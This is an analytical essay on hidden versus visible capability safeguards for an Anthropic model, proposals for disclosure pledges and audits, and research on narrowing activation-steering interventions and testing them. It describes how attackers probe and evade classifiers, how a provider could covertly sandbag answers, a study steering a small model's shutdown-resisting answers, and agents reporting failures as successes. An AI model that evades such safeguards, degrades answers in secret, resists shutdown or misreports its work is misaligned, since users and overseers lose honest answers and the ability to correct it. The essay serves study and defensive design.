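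An attacker can also probe a hidden safeguard, but this takes more attempts. The safeguard has to make answers worse, so the attacker can look for the drop in quality. Suppose the model normally solves a task 80 percent of the time, and steering lowers this to 50 percent. The attacker would need about 36 attempts at each of two versions of a request to tell them apart, accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. With a visible notice, the attacker would need only one attempt at each.

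The people best able to run the 72 tests are the ones Anthropic most wanted to stop. A rival laboratory can run thousands of automated tests, and it knew from the system card that there was something to look for. A student with one disappointing training script has neither the budget nor much reason to run 72. Concealment would still hinder less organized attackers, and it would slow down a rival that had to repeat the tests for many kinds of request.

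### Whether visible safeguards have to be broad

The second premise depends on how attackers adapt. If they reword a restricted request until its score falls just below the threshold, the provider can lower the threshold or train the classifier on the reworded versions. Either change may also flag legitimate requests with similar wording. Anthropic acknowledged making a choice of this kind in the revised system card. It said it had prioritized the robustness and coverage of Fable's classifiers to launch sooner, and would improve their precision afterwards.

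That explanation implies that a safeguard's breadth depends partly on how much time there is to develop it. Anthropic's developer account likewise said that robust safeguards take time to get right and that hidden ones were a way to release the model quickly. The company could have avoided both a broad safeguard and a hidden one by releasing Fable 5 later, but its argument compares only two ways of meeting the launch date and leaves out the drawbacks of a delay.

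Visible safeguards can become narrower over time. Anthropic narrowed the one for biology in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but it also chose a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable.

The most relevant classifier is the one for AI development, which Anthropic counted among those with the lowest false-positive rates after about three months of visible operation. This suggests, but does not prove, that a visible safeguard on this work does not have to stay broad. A narrow classifier that rivals can easily evade would also have few false positives, and Anthropic has not published how many restricted requests get through.

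The third premise is hard to dispute when the restricted requests resemble legitimate ones, because any extension of the boundary then takes in some of both. Anthropic warned of more false positives when it apologized, which fits this premise. The company told Goldman that they could come from refining the classifiers to respond to new threats. There are no published before-and-after figures for AI development, so outsiders cannot tell how large the increase was.

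### Fewer mistakes or less harm

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that a wrong flag do no more damage when it is hidden than when it is visible. In the earlier worked example, a hidden mistake took up about three and a half times as many extra hours of a customer's time as a visible one.

Customers who receive a notice can also complain. On its help page, Anthropic asks users to report legitimate work that the safeguards keep blocking, and says these reports help it narrow the safeguards. A hidden safeguard produces no such reports, because customers do not know they were flagged.

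Anthropic could reply that it does not depend on complaints. Staff or another model can review a sample of flagged requests and estimate how many are wrong. This would catch obvious errors, such as a flagged spreadsheet question. It would not resolve the case of the student and the engineer who send identical code, because the reviewer has the same text as the classifier. A complaint can add what the text leaves out, such as the name of a course or the size of the planned model. (A rival can lie in a complaint too, so the provider would still have to check it.)

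Losing these reports also makes the provider's own figures less reliable. If reviewers mistake legitimate requests for restricted ones, they count false positives as correct flags. The measured error rate is then too low, and there are no complaints to reveal the mistake. Hiding the safeguard therefore makes a promise of very few false positives harder to check, while the lack of complaints makes it easier to believe.

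### Suspicion among people who were never flagged

Once customers know that a provider may secretly weaken some answers, any bad answer on a related subject can look deliberate. In a hypothetical set of 10 million requests, 200,000 concern machine learning. The safeguard alters the answers to 3,000 of these, or 0.03 percent of the total, and makes them all visibly bad. The model also makes ordinary mistakes in 10 percent of the other 197,000 answers, or 19,700.

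| Bad answers on machine learning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened by the safeguard | 3,000 | 13% |
| Ordinary mistakes | 19,700 | 87% |

A customer who gets a bad answer cannot tell which row of the table it belongs to. If every customer counted there suspects sabotage, most are wrong, but they may still spend time testing the model or move their work elsewhere. Making the hidden safeguard more precise does little to help, because the model still makes ordinary mistakes. Reliably notifying customers when the safeguard intervenes removes the doubt for everyone, since those who get no notice know that it did not intervene.

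Anthropic published the policy but hid each use of it. Suspicion on this scale was possible only because people knew about the policy. Disclosing nothing would have prevented it for a while, but the discovery would then have been far more damaging. Anthropic's visible safeguards, by contrast, disclose each use and keep only the details secret, such as the classifier's threshold. Critics mostly objected to the secrecy about each use, and ending that secrecy would help attackers less than publishing the threshold would.

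### A conflict with the model's own standards

Hidden weakening may also contradict what Anthropic trains Claude to do. Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, asks Claude to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Forethought thinks the original safeguard plausibly conflicted with this standard. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user "categorically misaligned".

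One answer is that the constitution governs the model's choices, not the provider's. Anthropic had also disclosed the policy. The strength of the first argument depends on the method, which Anthropic did not disclose. If software adds a written instruction to give a poor answer without saying so, the model has to mislead the user to follow it. If the method is a steering vector or an adapter, the model may not detect any change.

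The distinction matters less to customers, because the answer they rely on comes from both the model and everything the provider has placed around it. Training also limits what models do, often without notice, but it changes the model for everybody, so outside researchers can study the result. Forethought points out that a conditional intervention is easier to hide, because a company can introduce or withdraw it quickly and confine it to a small group of users.

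The same technique could serve purposes other than safety. Forethought's examples include making an honest model less honest on sensitive questions and making an impartial one favor a particular company or government. An intervention could apply only to members of one political party, or to a single person. Governments that have pressed social media companies to hide or promote certain speech could put similar pressure on AI companies once the tools exist. Forethought does not accuse Anthropic of any of this, but it worries that published standards for a model's behavior lose much of their value if a provider can override them in secret.

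### A pledge and a system spec

Forethought proposes two voluntary measures. In the first, companies would pledge not to use undisclosed, conditional interventions that degrade or alter answers, and to disclose any conditional interventions prominently. An employee who discovered an undisclosed one could then reasonably report it as a breach, just as if the company had violated its published standards for the model.

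The requirement of prominence matters because a simple ban on undisclosed interventions would have allowed Anthropic's original safeguard, which the company had described in a new section of the system card. The safeguard would have violated a requirement of prominent disclosure, as well as a stricter pledge to notify each affected user. A workable pledge therefore has to specify whether the company must disclose the policy, each use of it, or both.

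The second measure extends the model spec, a document such as Claude's constitution that describes how a model should behave. A company could declare that its model spec applies equally to every product built around the model, or it could publish a separate "system spec" covering the model, classifiers and interventions together. Under the first option, the constitution's sentence on sandbagging would rule out hidden weakening but allow a visible fallback, since users can see from the notice that a different model has answered.

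Anthropic's developer documentation already covers some of what a system spec would contain. It lists the categories of refusal, what happens after each one, and how a developer can recognize a fallback. But it describes only interventions that produce a refusal or a fallback, and a promise that all fallbacks are visible does not rule out a steering vector that produces neither. A system spec would also need to state that the list is complete and, ideally, give the error rate of each classifier.

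A customer needs to know that a safeguard exists, what subject it covers and when it has acted. The provider might object that publishing more details helps attackers, but most of the details that protect users are of little use for evasion. The provider could keep the exact threshold and the training examples secret.

### What outside verification would need

Forethought regards pledges as weak protection and wants third-party verification to follow. Sending test requests would not be enough. If an undisclosed intervention affected 0.03 percent of ordinary traffic, a tester would have to send about 10,000 random requests to have a 95 percent chance of triggering it once:

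1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The tester would then have to find the one altered answer among 10,000. If the intervention applied only to certain organizations, and the tester's account belonged to none of them, no number of requests would reveal it.

An auditor would therefore need access to the systems that serve the model. They could inspect the rules for when software changes a prompt, adds a steering vector or loads an adapter, and compare those rules with the published spec. They would also need a record of every intervention on a sample of real requests, including requests from organizations the company did not choose for the audit.

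Records can be incomplete, so the auditor should be able to check them independently. One way is to rerun a sampled request on the unmodified model, with the same text and settings, and compare its next-token probabilities with those from the live system. The two sets should match, apart from small rounding differences, unless something has altered the live model. To catch prompt modification, the auditor would have to start from the text the customer sent, not the text the model received.

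This comparison works only if the auditor tests the system that customers use. A company could show the auditor a copy without the intervention, or switch the intervention off during the inspection. Unannounced checks and secure records of which software ran on each server would make that harder. The auditor would also see private conversations and details of real safeguards, so the company would have reason to limit what the auditor could copy or publish, but no reason to prevent the auditor from reporting an undisclosed intervention.

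## Making the intervention narrower, and testing it

Whether or not a provider hides a steering safeguard, the harm to customers flagged by mistake depends on how much the vector changes besides the behavior it targets. Researchers have tried several ways to limit these side effects. Some make steering less damaging while it is on, which helps customers flagged by mistake. Others mainly keep steering off during ordinary requests, so they don't help a customer whose request still triggers it. Nearly all the experiments concern refusal or toxic language, so it is unclear how well the methods would work when steering targets a technical skill.

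### Training the model to tolerate steering

An early method, KL-then-steer, retrains the model so that steering changes little on ordinary prompts. Stickland and colleagues gave ordinary chatbot questions to a steered copy of Llama 2 7B and to the unsteered original, and trained the steered copy to match the original's next-token probabilities. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

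loss = sum over tokens of p_steered · ln(p_steered / p_original)

Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent. If the steered copy gives them 60 and 40 percent, the loss is 0.31. If training brings the steered copy's probabilities to 85 and 15 percent, the loss falls to 0.01.

Steering still works on jailbreaks after this training because jailbreaks don't resemble the questions on which the model learned to resist the vector. The table shows the results of steering the model away from harmful answers on every request.

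| Strength (magnitude) | Successful jailbreaks: original | Successful jailbreaks: retrained | MT-Bench: original | MT-Bench: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.4% | 6.53 | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 19.3% | 17.7% | 6.05 | 6.43 |
| 0.75 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 4.67 | 5.17 |

At a strength of 0.5, retraining reduced the loss in conversational quality from 0.48 points to 0.20. At 0.75 it helped proportionally less, reducing the loss from 1.86 points to 1.46. The paper's headline figure, 44 percent fewer successful jailbreaks, comes from adding an adapter trained for harmlessness. Without the adapter, steering the retrained model reduced successful jailbreaks by only about 13 percent.

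MT-Bench questions are harmless, and the vector was on for all of them, so a wrongly flagged customer would get this improvement. Retraining the small model took only about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Because unflagged customers also get the retrained weights, Stickland and colleagues switched the vector off in an eighth of the training batches to protect the answers those customers receive. Without that step, the retrained model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench with the vector off, instead of 6.63.

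The retrained model also tolerated a vector for a different purpose. With a vector against sycophancy at strength 1, it chose the user's suggested answer on 35 percent of questions, compared with 41 percent for the original model, and answered correctly more often. A provider might therefore be able to replace its vector without retraining the model each time.

Protecting legitimate machine learning work would be harder. The provider could add students' training scripts to the ordinary prompts, but training on them might also weaken the vector's effect on restricted requests that look similar. Li and colleagues had a similar problem with RMU, where training on harmless text close to the target restored some of the unwanted knowledge.

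### Scaling the strength to the request

A provider can also leave the weights alone and vary the strength. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a small classifier to give each token a score g between 0 and 1, which multiplies the steering:

h' = h + g·α·v

With α at 8, a token that scores 0.9 is steered at a strength of 7.2, and a token that scores 0.1 is steered at a strength of 0.8. The researchers trained the classifier on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the classifier adds only about 8,000 operations per token at each steered layer.

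The comparison used the settings at which each method reduced toxicity most without raising perplexity by more than 5 percent or lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3 percent. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a fixed vector reduced the toxicity score from 29.4 to 14.2 percent, and scaling the same vector reduced it to 9.8 percent. MMLU accuracy was about 73 percent with either method, compared with 74.2 percent without steering.

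In an informal demonstration, scaling reduced the side effects on an unrelated request. The researchers steered a model away from talking about bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale. The model continued with text about program code when the vector was fixed, but with scaling it told a story about an old man and his children, even though the maximum strength was twice as high.

Scaling the vector by the classifier's score can help a wrongly flagged customer if most of their tokens score low, but someone whose text closely resembles a restricted request still gets nearly the full vector. As with the gate in *CLEAR*, scaling also slightly changes how the model handles unflagged requests, unless the provider adds an on-off trigger that must fire before any steering is applied.

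Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, go further by adding a second vector that counteracts the first. One vector pushes toward refusal, and the other pushes toward answering:

h' = h + λ_r·v_refuse + λ_c·v_comply

Both strengths depend on where the request's activation lies along directions associated with refusal and harmfulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmless prompts that sound dangerous received an average λ_c of about 0.3, while the averages for different kinds of jailbreak ranged from −0.11 to 0.10.

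AdaSteer applies steering to every request, so its results on harmless prompts show what can happen when a safeguard steers a harmless request by mistake. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks the model resisted and the percentage of alarming but harmless prompts it answered, with and without the second vector.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: both vectors | Jailbreaks resisted: refusal vector only | Harmless prompts answered: both vectors | Harmless prompts answered: refusal vector only |
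|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 91.6 | 97.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.7 | 92.9 | 91.1 | 79.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.9 | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.2 |

In Llama, the second vector prevented many mistaken refusals with almost no downside. In Gemma, it prevented few and weakened the defense by about 6 points. A capability safeguard would need a similar direction that separates legitimate from restricted engineering, but no such direction can distinguish the student from the engineer when both send the same code.

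### Choosing the smallest strength that works

A fixed steering strength has to be high enough for the requests that are hardest to steer, so it is needlessly high for the rest. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) instead tries several strengths on each flagged request and keeps the smallest that works.

The study used a very small model (0.8 billion parameters) and multiple-choice questions about simulated shutdowns, in which one answer accepted the shutdown and the other kept the process running. When a classifier flagged a question and the model favored the second answer, the software tried up to five steering strengths, from 0.01 to 0.20. It used the first that changed the answer without moving much probability away from the two valid options. If none did, it kept the original answer.

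The method had very little effect. Davaripour tested 192 new scenarios, each with the answer options in both orders. The classifier caught 72 of 96 shutdown scenarios, which gave 84 cases where the model preferred to keep running, and steering changed only two of them. The classifier also wrongly flagged 8 of 96 control scenarios, but none of their answers changed. This is weak evidence of safety because those scenarios gave only 16 cases, and steering would be expected to change about 0.4 of them at the rate it changed its intended targets.

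In a capability safeguard, this method could leave the answer to a wrongly flagged spreadsheet question unchanged if the provider could check that the answer contained no restricted skill. A student's training script would still suffer, because the software would keep raising the strength until the script got worse. The check would also take a lot of work, since the quality of a training script may be unclear until someone runs it, whereas a choice between two answers can be evaluated from one token.

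An option that takes less compute is to choose one strength in advance for all flagged requests. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) suggests first finding the highest strength that can be used before the text clearly breaks down. The provider then picks the strength within that limit that has the greatest effect while keeping the loss of quality below a set threshold.

### Leaving ordinary activations alone

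Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, calculate the steering from the part of an activation that ordinary prompts hardly use. They collect activations from harmless prompts and find the directions along which these activations are close to zero. These directions approximate what mathematicians call a null space. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, and a second matrix M, fitted to harmful prompts, turns that part into a refusal vector:

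h' = h + α·M·P·h

Suppose activations have three numbers and ordinary prompts use only the first two. A spreadsheet question with the activation (0.8, 0.3, 0) has a zero in the third position, so P reduces it to all zeros and the model answers normally. For a restricted request at (1.0, 0.5, 2.0), P leaves (0, 0, 2.0), which M turns into the full steering vector. For a student's script at (0.9, 0.4, 1.5), P leaves (0, 0, 1.5), which M turns into three-quarters of that vector.

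The researchers compared this method with adding the refusal vector to every request. The table gives percentages for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Measure | No steering | Refusal vector always on | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Alarming but harmless prompts answered | 97.2 | 71.6 | 95.6 |
| Competition mathematics | 67.0 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| School mathematics | 96.0 | 1.0 | 95.0 |

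The gain is large, but it comes from applying almost no steering to ordinary prompts. Combined with a trigger, the method would help someone whose spreadsheet question was flagged by mistake, but much less someone whose work resembles the restricted kind. The provider could add such work to the set of ordinary prompts, but that would leave fewer unused directions for recognizing restricted requests.

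The second matrix must also be learned, and it has nearly 17 million values per layer when activations have 4,096 numbers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues warn that this makes the method prone to overfitting when examples are scarce. In their toxicity tests, AlphaSteer did worse than a plain fixed vector on two of three models. Sheng and colleagues did not establish whether AlphaSteer works on larger models or on models that reason at length.

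A more conservative trigger also helps only the people whose requests it does not flag. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTSTEER* that CAST's threshold flagged many harmless mathematics questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Their own trigger averages each request's similarity to the refusal direction over all layers and steers only if the average is positive. It separated harmless questions from harmful ones more reliably. A safeguard on AI development could not simply reuse this trigger, because a model is unlikely to refuse a request for training code.

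### Cleaning the vector

Other methods change the vector itself, so they could help every customer who receives a steered answer. The simplest removes its overlap with a behavior the provider wants to protect. For a steering vector v and a protected direction u, both of length 1:

v' = v − (v·u)·u

In the earlier example of a vector for clumsy engineering, removing its 0.2 overlap with caution eliminates the shift toward caution at the steered layer. The new vector keeps 96 percent of the original push along v, since 1 − 0.2² = 0.96.

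*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that vectors could still produce the untargeted behavior as well as the intended one after the overlap was removed. This agrees with Ong and colleagues' finding that similarity between vectors is a poor guide to side effects.

*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) corrects for the overlaps among several directions at once. In Llama 3.2 3B, raising the strength of ordinary steering increased the target behavior and the spillover roughly in proportion. The correction gave a better balance between them at all five strengths tested.

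*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) does not require a list of behaviors to protect. It defines collateral damage as the average squared change along every meaningful direction f other than the target:

collateral damage = average of (f·(h' − h))²

It then searches for the new activation that reaches a chosen similarity to the target direction with the least collateral damage.

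*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) addresses attention, which determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. A steering vector can divert attention from the tokens that matter. The part of the vector responsible for this was small, so removing it preserved more than 95 percent of the steering effect. This could help with long requests, where the model has to find one relevant function among thousands of lines of code. But if a capability safeguard works mainly by disrupting the model, better attention could also restore some of the restricted skill.

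### Testing with the vector forced on

To measure how steering affects flagged customers, a provider has to bypass the trigger. It would run four sets of tasks twice, once with the vector forced off and once with it forced on.

The restricted set contains tasks that the safeguard is meant to make the model worse at, such as designing a training run for thousands of chips. Software should score these answers by running the code where possible, and the model should get several attempts at each task, since a determined user would make several. The adjacent set contains legitimate work that looks similar, such as university training scripts, scientific programs that run on many chips, and a reranker for a small travel app. The unrelated set covers spreadsheets, mathematics, writing and ordinary programming. Side-effect forecasts can help testers choose which behaviors to include.

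The safety set tests whether the steered model still refuses dangerous requests, both plainly worded and with a jailbreak added. It should also test whether the model reports its own failures honestly.

The table shows invented percentage scores for such a test. The fallback column is for a less capable model that the provider could use instead. The last column assumes that flagged tasks are otherwise typical of their set.

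| Invented test set | Vector forced off | Vector forced on | Fallback model | Share flagged | Trigger live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 80 | 40 | 45 | 90% | 44.0 |
| Adjacent but legitimate | 80 | 50 | 65 | 10% | 77.0 |
| Unrelated | 90 | 80 | 85 | 0.01% | 90.0 |
| Safety: jailbreaks refused | 95 | 75 | 93 | 1% | 94.8 |

In the first row, steering removes 40 points of restricted skill and switching to the fallback model removes 35, so the vector is strong enough to replace the fallback. The other rows show that its specificity is poor. For every 4 points of restricted skill it removes, it also removes 3 points on adjacent work and 1 point on unrelated work.

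Side effects are easier to interpret in points than as percentages of another score. Siu and colleagues divide the intended effect by the room left for improvement but leave side effects in raw points. Dividing side effects the same way could make a 1-point change near the end of the scale look very large.

Expected harm also depends on traffic. Suppose a million requests include 500 restricted ones, 5,000 adjacent ones and 994,500 unrelated ones. At the flag rates in the table, the trigger flags 450 restricted, 500 adjacent and about 99 unrelated requests, so flag precision is 43 percent.

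| Invented result per million requests | Steering | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted successes prevented | 180 | about 158 |
| Extra failures on adjacent work | 150 | 75 |
| Extra failures on unrelated work | about 10 | about 5 |

In this example, steering prevents slightly more restricted work than the fallback but causes twice as many failures for legitimate customers. A better trigger would reduce the harm from both methods, while a narrower vector would reduce only the harm from steering.

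As in the unlearning experiments, a benchmark run with steering applied only to flagged requests would miss most of the side effects. A test of 1,000 unrelated tasks would probably contain no flagged task, so the score would stay at 90 percent, but a customer whose unrelated request is flagged gets the steered model, which scores 80 percent. The safety score of 94.8 percent, measured with the trigger active, is similarly misleading because an attacker can set off the trigger on purpose.

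In Stickland and colleagues' experiments, steering the original Llama model at a strength of 0.5 lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05. When they steered only the requests that Llama Guard 2 flagged, the score returned to 6.53. The vector was just as damaging as before, but it was never applied because Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the questions.

The live test is still useful because it shows how the trigger and the vector work together. The provider should also score the flagged adjacent tasks separately. These tasks are probably the most similar to restricted work, so steering may damage them more than the average for the set suggests.

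The test sets have to be large enough to detect the damage. Suppose the tests with the vector on and off use separate samples of tasks, and we accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real drop. Detecting a drop in the success rate from 90 to 80 percent then takes about 200 tasks per sample, and detecting a drop from 90 to 88 percent takes nearly 4,000. Using the same tasks in both tests can reduce these numbers.

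### Long tasks need their own settings

A steering strength that works in a short chat may be wrong for an agent. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered several open models in ordinary chat and in a simple agent setup with dummy tools, and estimated the strength needed for half of the full effect. For steering Qwen 2.5 7B away from refusal, this strength was 17.0 in chat but only 6.2 in the agent setup. For steering Llama 3.1 8B toward refusal, it was slightly higher in the agent setup, at 5.9 compared with 4.8 in chat.

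In all five cases that Pinto compared in detail, steering had more effect on the agent than in chat at some strengths and less at others, so testing at one strength could give the wrong impression. Results at very high strengths can also be misleading. Steering OLMo 2 7B toward refusal had almost its full effect on the agent at a strength of 30, but the measured effect vanished at 43, after the model's output had stopped making sense.

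A provider should run long agent tasks at several steering strengths and record coherence at each. The vector should be on from the start in some runs and come on partway through in others, as it would if the trigger fired mid-task. Besides the final score, the provider should record how often the agent recovers from a mistake, how often it repeats a false start, and what share of its failures it reports as successes.

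### Checking real flags

Flag precision depends on real traffic, so people have to review a random sample of real flags to measure it. If they judge 120 of 400 flags to be correct, the estimated precision is 30 percent, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Reviewers also need the option to answer "cannot tell", since the text alone often does not show who is asking or why. Suppose they find 150 flags clearly right, 170 clearly wrong and 80 impossible to judge. The precision is then between 37.5 and 57.5 percent, before allowing for sampling error. Asking some of the flagged customers about their work might narrow that range, but a larger sample would not.

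The provider should also break the results down by field and type of organization, because wrong flags can be concentrated in a few groups.
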